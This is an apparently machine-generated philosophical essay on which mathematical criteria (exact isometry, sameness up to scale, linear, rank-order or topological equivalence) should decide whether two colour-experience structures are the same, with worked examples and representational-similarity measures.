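# Criteria for sameness of structure in structuralist theories of experience

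## What structuralists claim about experience

Structuralism about conscious experience is the view that the relations between experiences, above all similarity, determine the phenomenal character of each experience. Phenomenal character is what it is like for a subject to have an experience, such as how red looks, how parmesan smells or how a chord sounds. A structuralist holds that red looks the way it does because it closely resembles orange, hardly resembles green, and stands in some definite relation to every other colour the subject could see. On a more traditional view, each experience has its own quality, which it would have whatever other experiences there were.

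If relations fix the character of experience, then two people whose colour experiences stand in the same relations see colours alike, and a machine with experiences in those relations would see them that way too. Whether the relations are the same depends on the criterion of sameness, which specifies the transformations that preserve a structure. The candidates range from preserving exact distances to preserving only topology, which lets distances change freely. Between these are criteria that allow all distances to be rescaled by a common factor, allow any invertible linear map, or preserve only rank order. Structuralists usually leave the choice open.

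### Colour and quality spaces

Structuralists have worked out the case of colour in the most detail. People with normal colour vision can make many comparisons of similarity, such as that red looks more like orange than like green. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, describe how psychophysicists, who measure how perception varies with stimuli, use such comparisons to build a quality space, a model in which experienced qualities are points and greater distance stands for less similarity. Their subjects match colours or tell them apart, and the experimenters look for the just noticeable difference (JND), the smallest stimulus difference a subject can reliably detect. The familiar dimensions of colour space are hue, saturation and lightness. An international standards body for light and colour designed one widely used version, CIE L\*a\*b\*,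 so that distances reflect how different two colours look. Other methods yield somewhat different spaces, and Fink and colleagues concede that it is too early to say which of them captures the true order of colour experience, or whether there is a single one.

A position in such a space is defined only by its relations to the other positions. The philosopher Austen Clark, whom Fink and colleagues quote, could define orange only as a reddish yellow, as similar to red as to yellow, complementary to turquoise, and so on. Fink and colleagues call the consequence phenomenal holism, meaning that the whole structure determines the character of each experience in it. On this account, the colour space of people with red–green colour blindness has a different shape, so every colour, including blue and yellow, looks different to them.

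The criterion of sameness matters more if holism is true, because the whole structure then fixes each part. Fink and colleagues expect colour spaces to vary from person to person, since retinas and visual cortices vary. If any difference in exact distances makes a different structure, then under holism probably no two people have ever seen the same red. A looser criterion allows two people to see the same red even if the distances in their colour spaces differ somewhat. Structuralists who want to say that normally sighted people see roughly alike have to either loosen the criterion or replace sameness with degrees of resemblance between whole spaces.

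### Two strengths of the claim

Structuralism comes in a metaphysical and a methodological version. The metaphysical claim is that what an experience is like consists entirely in its relations to other experiences. The methodological claim is only that these relations are enough to identify an experience, so a scientist can use them to pick out a particular shade of red and leave open whether something further makes it red. People who believe in qualia, the intrinsic qualities that experiences have on the traditional view, can accept the methodological claim and reject only the metaphysical one.

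Fink and colleagues say they are sympathetic to the metaphysical claim but rest their argument on the methodological one. In *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, Lyre (2022), writing alone, sets out a bolder programme that treats specific experiences as strictly relational. In *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, Kob (2023) instead defends the method separately from the philosophy mixed into it, because that philosophy may put off sceptical scientists.

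The best-known objection to the metaphysical claim is that structure does not fully determine the character of an experience. Chalmers (2012), in *Phenomenal Structuralism*, illustrates this with a colour experience described by three coordinates. If the axes are redness, blueness and brightness, in that order, pure red may have the coordinates (1, 0, 1). If the first two axes are swapped, pure blue has the same coordinates. The numbers alone therefore do not determine which colour the subject sees. Labelling the axes "redness" and "blueness" would determine it, but the labels are not structural, and a structuralist who needs them has given up the claim that relations are enough.

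A structuralist can answer that the axes differ in further structural ways, so that exchanging them would disturb the relations between colours. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, gives this answer some support, observing that CIE L\*a\*b\* space is far from homogeneous and may lack the symmetries that inverted-colour scenarios require. If it does lack them, someone whose colours had been exchanged would give different similarity judgments. But the strength of this answer depends on the criterion for sameness of structure, because much of the irregularity of colour space lies in its distances, and a criterion that ignores distances leaves that irregularity out.

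Chalmers has a further argument, which cannot be answered by appealing to irregularity. Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She could learn every mathematical fact about the state people are in when they see a rose and still not know what seeing a rose is like. Chalmers concludes that the metaphysical claim is false. A committed structuralist will deny that there is any further fact for Mary to miss, and the two sides have little common ground on this point. *Three arguments against metaphysical structuralism in consciousness research* (Negro, 2025) has since added to the case against the metaphysical claim. Chalmers nonetheless accepts a weaker, methodological version, on which the core of a science of consciousness deals with structure, and Mary could follow that core from inside her room.

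The choice of criterion matters to metaphysical structuralists because, on their view, it determines whether two experiences have the same character, and to methodological structuralists because it determines what a researcher must find before claiming a match.

### The second step: from experience to brain

Neurophenomenal structuralism adds the claim that the structure of experience reappears in the structure of neural states. Fink and colleagues state this formally, using maps between structures, where a structure is a set of elements together with relations on them. A homomorphism is a map that carries related elements of one structure to related elements of another. An isomorphism is a homomorphism that also pairs the elements one to one and preserves the relations in both directions. Fink and colleagues expect the map from neural states to experiences to be many-to-one, since people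 whose neurons die or rewire can go on seeing colours as before. From this they derive a structural similarity constraint, which says that whatever in the brain underlies a family of experiences must share the structure of that family.

A 2009 experiment by Brouwer and Heeger, which Fink and colleagues reinterpret, illustrates the constraint. Brouwer and Heeger scanned subjects' brains while showing them eight colours of equal lightness, evenly spaced around a ring in CIE L\*a\*b\* space, and plotted the activity patterns in two dimensions. In V4, a region of the visual cortex, the patterns formed a closed loop that did not cross itself, with the pattern for red nearer to the one for orange than to the one for green. The patterns in V1, an earlier region, formed no such loop, even though the researchers could decode the colour better from V1 than from V4. In the motion area MT+, the patterns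 were arranged randomly. Fink and colleagues conclude that V4 is the best current candidate for the neural basis of colour experience and that V1 probably is not one.

The V1 result shows that a brain area can carry information about colour without arranging colours as people experience them. The V4 result is harder to interpret. V4 shares a closed loop in the right order with the colour ring, but that is a fairly weak similarity, and Fink and colleagues grant that V4 does not capture the colour space perfectly. So V4 has the structure of colour experience if structure means the order of colours around the ring, but not if it means the exact distances between them. Fink and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the constraint as comparative, with V4 fitting better than its rivals. This is enough for choosing among brain areas, but it does not yet give a criterion for when two structures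 are the same.

### "Structure-preserving" is an incomplete phrase

A small example shows how much depends on naming the relations. Suppose someone has experiences of red, orange and green, with distance 1 between red and orange, 2 between orange and green, and 3 between red and green. Suppose also that a system has three internal states, *x*, *y* and *z*, with distance 1 between *x* and *y*, 3 between *y* and *z*, and 4 between *x* and *z*. The three experiences can be paired one to one with the three states in six ways.

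- If the only relation to preserve is "is different from", all six pairings preserve it.
- If the relation is "is the most similar pair", two pairings do, those that match red and orange with *x* and *y* in either order.
- If the whole ranking of distances must survive, one pairing does.
- If the distances themselves must survive, none does.

The experiences and the internal states are the same throughout, and the claim that a structure-preserving map exists goes from trivial to false.

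Several of the writers already named have noticed that criteria at one end of this range are trivially easy to meet. Fink and colleagues admit that if researchers recorded only how many experiences a person can distinguish, they might find a match in any area of the brain. Kleiner argues more generally that unless both structures are given beforehand, one can always define the missing one so that the map preserves it. He also objects to maps from brain to experience. Such a map would have to skip the many neural states that underlie no experience and the many neural relations that correspond to nothing felt, and if it may skip both, a suitable map always exists. He prefers a map from experience to brain, which requires every experience to have a counterpart and the counterparts to stand in the same relations. Chalmers raises a related worry, known in the philosophy of science as Newman's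 problem. If any assignment of numbers to experiences counts as a dimension of experience, then any collection of experiences that is not too large will fit the structuralist's description. The dimensions therefore have to be natural ones. Lyre looks for a solution in spatial and temporal relations in the brain.

Fink and colleagues describe the relations to be preserved as graded similarity and difference, and say in a note that they remain neutral on whether the structure is metrical, that is, whether it includes distances. Their wording fits several criteria for sameness of structure. They write that neural states must preserve the grouping of one experience closer to a second than to a third, which is a ranking. They also treat closeness in neural activity as an indicator of degrees of similarity, which comes nearer to distances. And they cite, as comparable to their own view, a proposal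 by the neuroscientist John-Dylan Haynes for a map that preserves topology. Their neutrality is defensible in a paper about finding neural correlates, but it would leave the main question unanswered in a paper about whether two subjects have the same experience.

Later work has not closed the gap. Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, loosely describe a structure-preserving map as one that preserves the relations among objects. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that defines objects by the arrows between them. The arrows may stand for any relation one chooses, such as similarity, inclusion, preference or numerical ratings. They also distinguish relations between experiences, such as those in a colour space, from relations among the parts of a single experience. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*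 (2026) deals with the second kind. It starts from the side-by-side arrangement of words on a page that someone is reading, and looks for causal relations in the brain that could mirror that arrangement.

Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, doubt that relations among activity patterns are enough to determine what a subject experiences, whichever criterion for sameness of structure is used. In their view, experience also depends on the computational context, because that context determines what the dimensions of a neural activation space are. If they are right, two systems could have all the same distances between their internal states and still have experiences that differ in character.

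### Kleiner and Ludwig's test

One way to narrow the choice is to ask which mathematical structures belong to experience and which ones researchers added for convenience. Kleiner argues that the standard methods add a good deal for convenience. Clark's method starts from judgments of the form "this is more similar to the reference than that is", which yield an ordering, and then places the colours in a Euclidean space whose distances reproduce that ordering. Kleiner accepts the ordering but rejects the Euclidean space, because the judgments do not supply its distances or the infinitely many extra points that come with them. David Rosenthal's method counts the just noticeable differences between two qualities, but Kleiner replies that people do not experience colours as a certain number of steps apart.

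Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, propose a general test. They find that earlier writers had in effect required only that the points of the structure correspond to aspects of experience (the paper's neutral term for qualities, qualia or phenomenal properties) and that the structure satisfy its own axioms. These conditions are far too easy to meet. If a distance function on colours meets them, so does the same function multiplied by any positive number. Any set of colours can also carry a topology in which every subset counts as open, and another in which only a single arbitrary division of the set does. These two topologies are incompatible, yet both can be shown to meet the conditions without examining colour experience.

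Their own test uses variations, which are changes from one experience to another. A variation may preserve a structure or break it, and it may change an aspect of experience or leave it unchanged. A structure belongs to experience only if, for each of its relations, some aspect of experience changes whenever a variation breaks that relation, and only then.

Kleiner and Ludwig's worked example has three colour chips. The reference chip's colour stays fixed, and the other two vary. Suppose the left chip looks less similar to the reference than the right chip does. The experience then includes, besides the three colours, an experience of relative similarity, which holds of the left and right colours in that order. Their candidate structure is an ordering in which one colour comes before another if and only if the subject experiences it as less similar to the reference.

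Swapping the colours of the two varying chips breaks the ordering between the left and right colours. It also removes the corresponding aspect of the experience, in which the left colour looks less similar to the reference than the right one. If both colours are replaced with new ones, the ordering and the aspect both survive when the new left colour again looks less similar to the reference than the new right one, and both are lost when it does not. Both are also lost if a chip disappears. No variation changes one without the other, so the ordering passes the test.

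The ordering passes rather easily, because Kleiner and Ludwig define it by the experience of relative similarity, so one could hardly change without the other. The argument depends mainly on the premise that there is such an experience in addition to the colours, and it will not persuade readers who think that people judge relative similarity but do not feel it. Kleiner and Ludwig also assume that the ordering is transitive (if one colour is less similar to the reference than a second, and the second than a third, then the first is less similar than the third), and they acknowledge that only experiment can settle whether it is.

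The test affects the choice of criterion by putting the burden of proof on anyone who claims that exact distances belong to colour experience. They have to identify an aspect of experience that changes when, and only when, the amount of difference changes. A rescaled distance would need its own such aspect. Kleiner and Ludwig argue that a topology of regions in the visual field also passes the test, because we experience the positions in a region as unified. Experience may therefore have several structures, and since the test does not rank them, structuralists still have to argue which one fixes its character.

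### What it is like, and whether it is like anything

No criterion for sameness of structure can show that a system has experiences. Suppose a computer file lists the CIE L\*a\*b\* coordinates of a thousand colours. The distances between its entries exactly match those in the colour space, so the file meets even the strictest criterion, but nobody would conclude that it experiences red. Structuralism starts from experiences that stand in relations to one another. Even the thinnest version Chalmers considers has to specify that its dimensions are dimensions of experience, which the mathematics alone does not establish.

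Structuralists generally accept that explaining the character of an experience does not by itself explain what makes a state conscious. Fink and colleagues say that their constraint does not identify a general mechanism of consciousness. They allow that activity in the prefrontal cortex might be necessary for conscious experience even if it does not reproduce the structure of colour. Kleiner points out that most existing theories of consciousness address whether a given state or stimulus is conscious and explain little about its character.

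*How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* concerns tests of how an experience is, and it holds that researchers need some form of first-person access, however indirect, to obtain the structure of experience that they want to map onto the brain. Human subjects provide this access through similarity judgments, but when a machine's consciousness is in doubt, so is whether its judgments report any experience. A researcher can still compare the machine's representational geometry, the pattern of distances among its internal states for a set of stimuli, with a human quality space. A match would support the claim that colours look to the machine roughly as they look to people, provided that it has colour experiences, that their structure follows that geometry, and that the criterion used is the right one for character.

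## Five criteria and how they are related

Defining sameness by permitted transformations has a precedent in geometry. In *A Comparative Review of Recent Researches in Geometry*, Felix Klein (1872) classified geometries by their groups of transformations. In a group, any two transformations carried out in succession equal a single transformation in the group, and every transformation has an inverse in the group that undoes it. Each group defines a geometry, which studies the properties that the group's transformations leave unchanged. School geometry ignores where a figure lies, how large it is and whether it is a mirror image, so its group consists of movements, changes of scale, reflections and their combinations.

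Two structures of experience are then the same if some member of the chosen group turns one into the other. The conditions on a group guarantee that if Ann's colour space is the same as Bob's, and Bob's is the same as Carol's, then Ann's is the same as Carol's. A standard such as "nearly the same distances" doesn't guarantee this, because small differences can add up.

Klein also noted that a larger group leaves fewer properties intact. Under the group of all point transformations, any surface can become any other, so no property distinguishes one surface from another. Adding something fixed to the structure restores lost properties, because the group then shrinks to the transformations that leave the addition unchanged. Chalmers's axis labels are such an addition, since they rule out exchanging the axes. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives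 a parallel from machine learning. Some systems represent words as points on axes with fixed meanings, such as from "bright" to "dark", so it makes no sense to treat rotated versions as equivalent.

Klein stressed that the choice of group for an abstract space is arbitrary and that all the resulting geometries have equal standing. A structuralist therefore cannot choose the criterion for sameness of structure on mathematical grounds alone.

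### Transforming numbers and transforming points

Psychologists know the same idea from scales of measurement. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years on whether human sensation can be measured, and ended up divided over what "measurement" means. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed classifying scales by how their numbers can be transformed without making them less useful.

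A nominal scale, such as the numbers on football shirts, allows any one-to-one substitution. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, allows any change that keeps the order. An interval scale allows multiplication by a positive constant and the addition of another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, allows only multiplication by a positive constant, as in converting feet to inches. Each of these groups of transformations contains the next, so Stevens's scales form a single sequence from least to most restrictive.

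The five criteria for sameness of experience draw on both Stevens's transformations of numbers and Klein's transformations of the points of a space. Three of the criteria apply to distances, which are numbers. One requires the distances to stay the same, another allows them to be multiplied by a constant, and the third allows any change that keeps their order. The other two criteria, linear and topological equivalence, specify how the points may be transformed. Because the criteria come from two families, there is no reason to expect that all five can be ranked in a single order from strictest to loosest.

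### The definitions

Suppose two systems, such as two people or a person and a machine, respond to the same set of colour chips or other stimuli. Let *d*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first system's responses to stimuli *i* and *j*, and *d′*(*i*, *j*) the corresponding distance in the second system. Where the responses have coordinates, let *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ be the positions of the first and second systems' responses to stimulus *i*.

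- Exact isometry: *d′*(*i*, *j*) = *d*(*i*, *j*) for every pair of stimuli. All distances agree, in the same unit.
- Sameness up to scale: there is one number *c* > 0 such that *d′*(*i*, *j*) = *c* · *d*(*i*, *j*) for every pair. All proportions between distances agree.
- Linear equivalence: there is an invertible matrix *M* such that *y*ᵢ = *Mx*ᵢ for every stimulus, ignoring shifts of the origin. Straight lines stay straight and parallel lines stay parallel, but lengths and angles may change.
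- Rank-order equivalence: *d*(*i*, *j*) < *d*(*k*, *l*) if and only if *d′*(*i*, *j*) < *d′*(*k*, *l*), for all stimuli *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. The same pairs are closer and the same pairs are farther apart.
- Topological equivalence: there is a one-to-one map from the whole of the first space onto the whole of the second, continuous in both directions. Roughly, the map neither tears the space nor glues parts of it together.

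Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a criterion that allows both rotations and stretching each axis by its own factor also allows every invertible linear map, which makes it as permissive as linear equivalence.

Linear equivalence is also the only one of the five criteria that requires coordinates, which similarity judgments do not supply. If the distances are Euclidean, coordinates can be recovered from them. Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, note that all the pairwise distances between points in a Euclidean space fix their positions, apart from a transformation that preserves distances, such as a rotation, a reflection or a shift. Exact isometry therefore implies linear equivalence. Sameness up to scale does too, since multiplying every coordinate by the same number is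 a linear map. If the distances fit no Euclidean space, the linear criterion does not apply.

The definition of rank-order equivalence has variants. It compares any two pairs of stimuli, including pairs with no stimulus in common, whereas Clark starts from judgments in which both pairs share a reference colour. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, calls these quadruple and triple comparisons, respectively. Another variant requires only that no strict inequality be reversed. This is too weak to be a criterion of sameness, because a system that responded identically to every stimulus would meet it.

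### One rectangle, four changes

Suppose a system responds to four stimuli with states at the corners of a rectangle: A at (0, 0), B at (3, 0), C at (0, 4) and D at (3, 4). The short sides AB and CD have length 3, the long sides AC and BD have length 4, and the diagonals AD and BC have length 5. The table shows how four changes affect these distances.

| Change | AB and CD | AC and BD | AD and BC |
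|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating the rectangle | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Doubling both coordinates | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Doubling the first coordinate only | 6 | 4 | 7.21 |
| Taking the square root of every distance | 1.73 | 2 | 2.24 |

A rotation preserves every distance, so the result has the same structure by the strictest criterion. Doubling both coordinates doubles every distance but keeps the proportions 3:4:5, so the result has the same structure only up to scale.

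Doubling only the first coordinate is an invertible linear map, since halving that coordinate undoes it. The old and new structures are therefore linearly equivalent. But A is closer to B than to C in the old structure, and closer to C in the new one. Someone with the old structure would judge the A stimulus more like B, and someone with the new structure would judge it more like C, yet under linear equivalence these two people have the same structure.

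Taking square roots has the opposite effect. The order of the distances survives, because a larger number has a larger square root, but the new distances do not fit in a plane. Four points in a plane whose distances are equal in pairs, as here, must form a rectangle, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of the two sides must add up to the square of the diagonal. The squares are now 3, 4 and 5, and 3 + 4 is not 5. The four points do fit in three dimensions, at alternate corners of a box with edges 1, √2 and √3. A linear map sends flat figures to flat figures, so no linear map can turn the rectangle into this figure.

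Linear and rank-order equivalence each accept a change that the other rejects, so neither is looser than the other. Both are looser than sameness up to scale, which is looser than exact isometry. Someone who finds matching distances too strict a standard can use either instead, and the choice affects which systems match. Showing that a machine's colour representation is a linear image of the human one does not establish that it ranks similarities as people do, or vice versa.

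### When the ranking fixes the distances

With only four stimuli, a ranking contains little information. A rectangle with sides 1 and 10 has diagonals of about 10.05, so its distances come in the same order as those of the 3-by-4 rectangle, although its shape is very different. Each added stimulus brings its distances to all the others into the ranking, so the shape can change less and less without changing the order.

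Arias-Castro considers points packed arbitrarily densely into a bounded, connected, open region of a Euclidean space. Any map from these points into a space of the same dimension that preserves the order of distances is a combination of rotation, reflection, shift and uniform scaling. Comparisons within triples of points are enough for this result. For two filled regions of this kind, rank-order equivalence is therefore the same criterion as sameness up to scale, and linear equivalence is looser than both.

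*Recovering metric from full ordinal information* (Le Gouic, 2015) extends the result beyond Euclidean space. It requires both spaces to be complete and geodesic, so any two points have a midpoint, whose distance from each is half the distance between them. The proof uses the ranking alone to identify midpoints. A midpoint of *w* and *x* is equally far from both, and no other point equally far from both is closer to them. A map that preserves the ranking therefore sends midpoints to midpoints. Repeated halving then fixes the proportions along each segment, and comparing segments shows that the map scales them all by the same factor.

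This theorem does not apply to the square-root example because that space has no midpoints, and adding more stimuli would not create any. Suppose two points are 4 apart, and therefore 2 apart once every distance has been replaced by its square root. A midpoint would have to be at distance 1 from each on the new measure, and so also on the old one. But no point can be within 1 of two points that are 4 apart.

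The ring of hues is a more realistic case. One can measure the distance between two hues along the ring or straight across it. Both measures rank the pairs of hues in the same order, but opposite hues are twice as far apart as hues a quarter-turn apart along the ring, and only about 1.41 times as far apart straight across it. The two versions are therefore the same by rank order but not up to scale. Le Gouic's theorem does not apply because the straight-line version lacks midpoints. For example, the point halfway between two opposite hues is the centre of the circle, which is not on the ring.

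The crossing of the two criteria therefore depends on what the spaces are like and is not merely an effect of having four stimuli. If colour experience fills a region in which any two colours have another exactly halfway between them, its ranking determines its distances up to scale. The theorems need infinitely many points, however, and Kleiner objects to adding these to a quality space for convenience. Experiments use finite sets of stimuli in any case.

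### Rings, strips and isolated points

The rectangle cannot illustrate topological equivalence. In a finite set every point is isolated, so every map out of it is continuous and any four points are topologically equivalent to any other four. The criterion is informative only for spaces that are continuous, or that researchers treat as continuous.

The fully saturated hues, for example, form a closed ring that runs from red through yellow, green and blue, then through purple back to red, while the visible wavelengths form a strip with two ends. Removing a point from the middle of the strip splits it in two, but removing any one point from the ring leaves it in one piece. A one-to-one map that is continuous in both directions would preserve the number of pieces, so no such map links the two. Continuity in one direction would not be enough. Bending a strip that lacks one end point into a ring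 is one-to-one and continuous, but the reverse map tears the ring at the join and sends neighbouring hues to opposite ends of the strip.

Within these limits, the criterion is very permissive. *An Elementary Expository Study* (2025) uses circles of radius 1 and 2 to show that topologically equivalent spaces can have different distances. A ring in which red and orange took up nine-tenths of the circumference would also meet the criterion. Linear equivalence implies topological equivalence, because every invertible linear map is continuous in both directions.

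Rank-order equivalence does not always imply topological equivalence. Adding 1 to every distance between different points of the hue ring leaves the ranking unchanged, and the new distances still obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. But no two hues are now closer than 1, so the ring has become an infinite set of isolated points. In Stevens's terms, adding a constant is allowed on an interval scale, where the zero point is a convention. Topology needs a true zero, because continuity concerns distances that shrink towards zero.

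A theorem in *Remarks on Ultrametrics and Metric-Preserving Functions* (2013) makes this precise for functions that turn any set of distances into another legitimate set of distances. Such a function leaves the topology of every space intact exactly when it is continuous at zero, as the square root is. Adding 1 to the non-zero distances makes the function jump at zero, so it can change the topology. To keep the ranking as well, the function must also be increasing, and many functions of this type are not (*Convergence of metric transformed spaces*, 2020). In *Strongly ultrametric preserving functions*, Dovgoshey (2024) proves a related result for ultrametric spaces, whose distances behave like those between the tips of a branching tree. For these spaces, the functions that always keep the topology are the ones that keep compactness. Compactness roughly means that some points in any infinite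 sequence must crowd together, which adding 1 to the non-zero distances prevents.

A map that preserves the ranking also preserves the topology if both spaces contain pairs of different points as close together as one likes. For any small distance in the second space, some pair of different points there is closer than that, and its counterpart in the first space lies at some distance *t*. Because the map preserves the ranking, it sends every pair closer than *t* to a pair within the chosen distance, so the map is continuous. The same argument shows that its inverse is continuous. Two continuous quality spaces with the same ranking therefore share a topology unless one of them has a smallest possible distance, as a space does when its smallest step is one just noticeable difference.

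### Matching with and without labels

The first four definitions use labelled matching, which pairs each response in one system with the other system's response to the same stimulus. In unlabelled matching, the structures are the same if some one-to-one pairing of responses satisfies the condition, even if it pairs responses to different stimuli. The definition of topological equivalence above is unlabelled. A labelled version would require the map that pairs responses to the same stimulus to be continuous in both directions.

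Suppose a second system has states at the same four corners of the rectangle but exchanges two of them, so that it responds to A as the first system responds to B, and vice versa. With labels, the systems fail to match on all four criteria that apply to finite sets. The distance from A to C is now 5 instead of 4, and the distance from A to D is 4 instead of 5, which rules out agreement in distances, proportions or ranking. The lines AC and BD, which were parallel, now cross, which rules out a linear map. Without labels, the systems match perfectly because their states occupy the same four corners.

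Structuralists need to know which kind of match they are claiming. On the metaphysical version of the view, only an experience's relations to other experiences count, so its relation to a colour chip does not. Two people whose colour spaces match without labels therefore have the same range of colour experiences, even if a particular chip gives them different ones. Labels are needed to determine whether a ripe tomato looks the same to both of them. One first finds which positions in the two spaces correspond, then checks whether the tomato evokes experiences at corresponding positions. The answer is definite only if exactly one pairing of the two spaces satisfies the criterion.

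*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) uses both kinds of matching on the same data. It compares similarity structures for colours from people with typical colour vision, people with atypical colour vision, the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two standard colour spaces. For labelled matching, it uses the Spearman correlation between the two sets of dissimilarities, which measures how well their rankings agree. For unlabelled matching, an algorithm searches for the pairing of colours that makes the two sets of dissimilarities agree best, and the score is the proportion of colours that it pairs correctly.

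The second test can fail where the first succeeds. If the colours fall into a few tight clusters, the large distances between clusters can produce a high correlation even when the small distances within each cluster do not match, and the algorithm will then confuse neighbouring colours. The second test also differs from the first in two ways. It drops the labels, and it uses the sizes of the dissimilarities, whereas the correlation depends only on their order. A difference between the two scores may therefore come from either change.

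### From criteria to measures

No two sets of real data match exactly by a demanding criterion, so researchers use graded measures of similarity. Klabunde and colleagues survey more than thirty such measures for neural networks and record which groups of transformations leave each score unchanged. In principle, a measure suits a criterion if its score stays the same under exactly the changes that the criterion allows.

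This requirement does not settle the choice of measure, because measures that share a criterion can weigh departures from a perfect match differently. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven freely available language models of about 7 billion parameters, using four measures that are unaffected by rotation, reflection and uniform scaling. On a test of common-sense reasoning, the model Falcon stood out from the others on two of the measures but much less on the other two. The average rank correlation between the measures was only 0.35 on this test, and 0.65 on a test of writing code.

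Topology is hard to measure from data because every real sample is a finite set of isolated points. The Geometry Score, one of the measures in the survey, deals with this by connecting points within a certain distance of each other and counting the holes in the resulting shape. It repeats the count for many distances. A well-sampled hue ring has one hole over a wide range of distances, and an open strip has none. But because the score depends on distances, an invertible linear map can change it, even though such a map never changes the topology. For instance, squeezing the ring into a thin ellipse makes the hole close at a much smaller distance.

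The table gives one measure for each criterion. In each row, "discards" lists properties that two structures can differ in and still count as the same.

| Criterion | Keeps | Discards | A measure used for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact isometry | Every distance, in its unit | Position, orientation, handedness | Orthogonal Procrustes distance: how far apart the two sets of points remain after the best rotation or reflection, once both are centred |
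| Sameness up to scale | Proportions between distances; angles | All of the above, and the unit | Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the two systems' tables of similarities between stimuli |
| Linear equivalence | Straight lines, parallels, number of dimensions | Angles, proportions between lengths in different directions, ranking of distances | Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of each system's dimensions that correlate best |
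| Rank-order equivalence | Which pairs are closer and which are farther apart | Amounts of distance; in some cases also the number of dimensions and the topology | Representational similarity analysis (RSA) with Spearman correlation |
| Topological equivalence | Connectedness, holes, number of dimensions | Distances, their ranking, straight lines | Geometry Score, as an approximation |

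## Exact distances, or distances up to a common scale

Exact isometry and sameness up to scale both require two colour spaces to have the same proportions, but only exact isometry also requires them to be the same size. If one space is twice as large as the other, they can therefore share a structure only under sameness up to scale. Choosing between the criteria first requires defining what "twice as large" means for experiences, since the difference between red and green is not a physical length.

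### A unit drawn from discrimination

The argument for exact distances starts from the fact that differences between experiences come in degrees. Two neighbouring greys on a paint card look slightly different, while black and white look very different. A viewer notices how large each difference is, as well as which is larger. If similarity fixes what colours are like, then degrees of similarity should help fix it too. The argument also requires a unit less arbitrary than the metre, and perceptual discrimination provides one, the just noticeable difference (JND).

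Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, builds quality spaces from this unit alone. He uses "mental qualities" to mean the qualitative properties of perceptual states, which he thinks can also occur unconsciously. He assumes that a person can tell two stimuli apart only if the stimuli produce different mental qualities. Experimenters control which stimulus a person receives but cannot independently check which quality it produces, so he infers the qualities from tests of which stimuli the person can tell apart.

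Experimenters establish a just noticeable difference (JND) statistically, by requiring the person to report a difference on a fixed percentage of trials, sometimes 50%, sometimes more. The experimenter starts from any colour, varies it in every possible direction until the person just notices a change, and repeats the procedure from each new colour. The space ends where a further change yields something the person cannot perceive at all. For Rosenthal, the number of JNDs between two stimuli is the only measure of how similar the corresponding qualities are. Each JND counts equally, even though it may correspond to a larger physical change in one part of the spectrum than in another.

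Rosenthal admits that mapping a whole colour space this way would take far too long. He offers the procedure as an account of what mental qualities are. For practical work he accepts multidimensional scaling, which Clark uses to turn judgments of relative similarity into a space. Doubling every distance in that space would leave all the judgments correct, so a unit of distance cannot be derived from them. Clark's construction therefore gives at most the proportions between distances, while Rosenthal's gives distances that can be compared by exact isometry.

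According to Rosenthal, Clark considered deriving relative similarity from counts of JNDs but decided against it because the distance between just-distinguishable stimuli varies. Rosenthal replies that this variation is minor compared with the faults of any other measure. If the variation is physical, it does no harm, for the reason already given. But if one JND among the blues looks larger than one among the yellows, the objection is serious, because counting JNDs would distort the degrees of similarity that the argument for exact distances relies on. A later section examines evidence on large colour differences that bears on whether the variation is physical or in how the colours look.

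Rosenthal in turn distrusts judgments of relative similarity. Orange is more like red than like green, but it is unclear whether red is more like turquoise or forest green. He also cites colour-matching experiments in which people were slower and less accurate at matching how colours appeared to them than at matching the colours of the objects. Clark's method is also harder to apply to animals, which cannot report similarity. Clark borrows a suggestion from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who counted one stimulus as more similar to a second than to a third if a response conditioned to the first carries over to the second but not to the third. Rosenthal objects that this leaves many stimuli uncompared and that different responses would probably give different results. Researchers can, however, train animals to respond to just noticeable differences.

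A complete list of which stimuli are just distinguishable from which forms a network, and counting the links between two stimuli gives a distance. Lyre's objection that JNDs cannot put experiences in order, because they provide only pairwise discriminations, is therefore mistaken as a point about mathematics. But the distance depends on which routes are permitted. On a hue ring of 20 steps, opposite hues are 10 steps apart around the ring, but only about 6 if the route may cut through the greys and the space is flat. Rosenthal has to specify the route, and he also needs an argument that the resulting order is the order in which people experience colours. He argues that an experience of red consists in things appearing as they do when one sees something red, so the order of the stimuli carries over to the appearances.

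### Twenty steps and two hundred

Suppose Ann can distinguish 20 evenly spaced steps around the ring of hues and Bob can distinguish 200. The table gives their distances in JNDs, counted along the ring.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Once round the ring | 20 | 200 |
| Hues a quarter-turn apart | 5 | 50 |
| Opposite hues | 10 | 100 |

Bob's distances are all ten times Ann's, so the rings are the same up to scale, with *c* = 10, but not exactly isometric.

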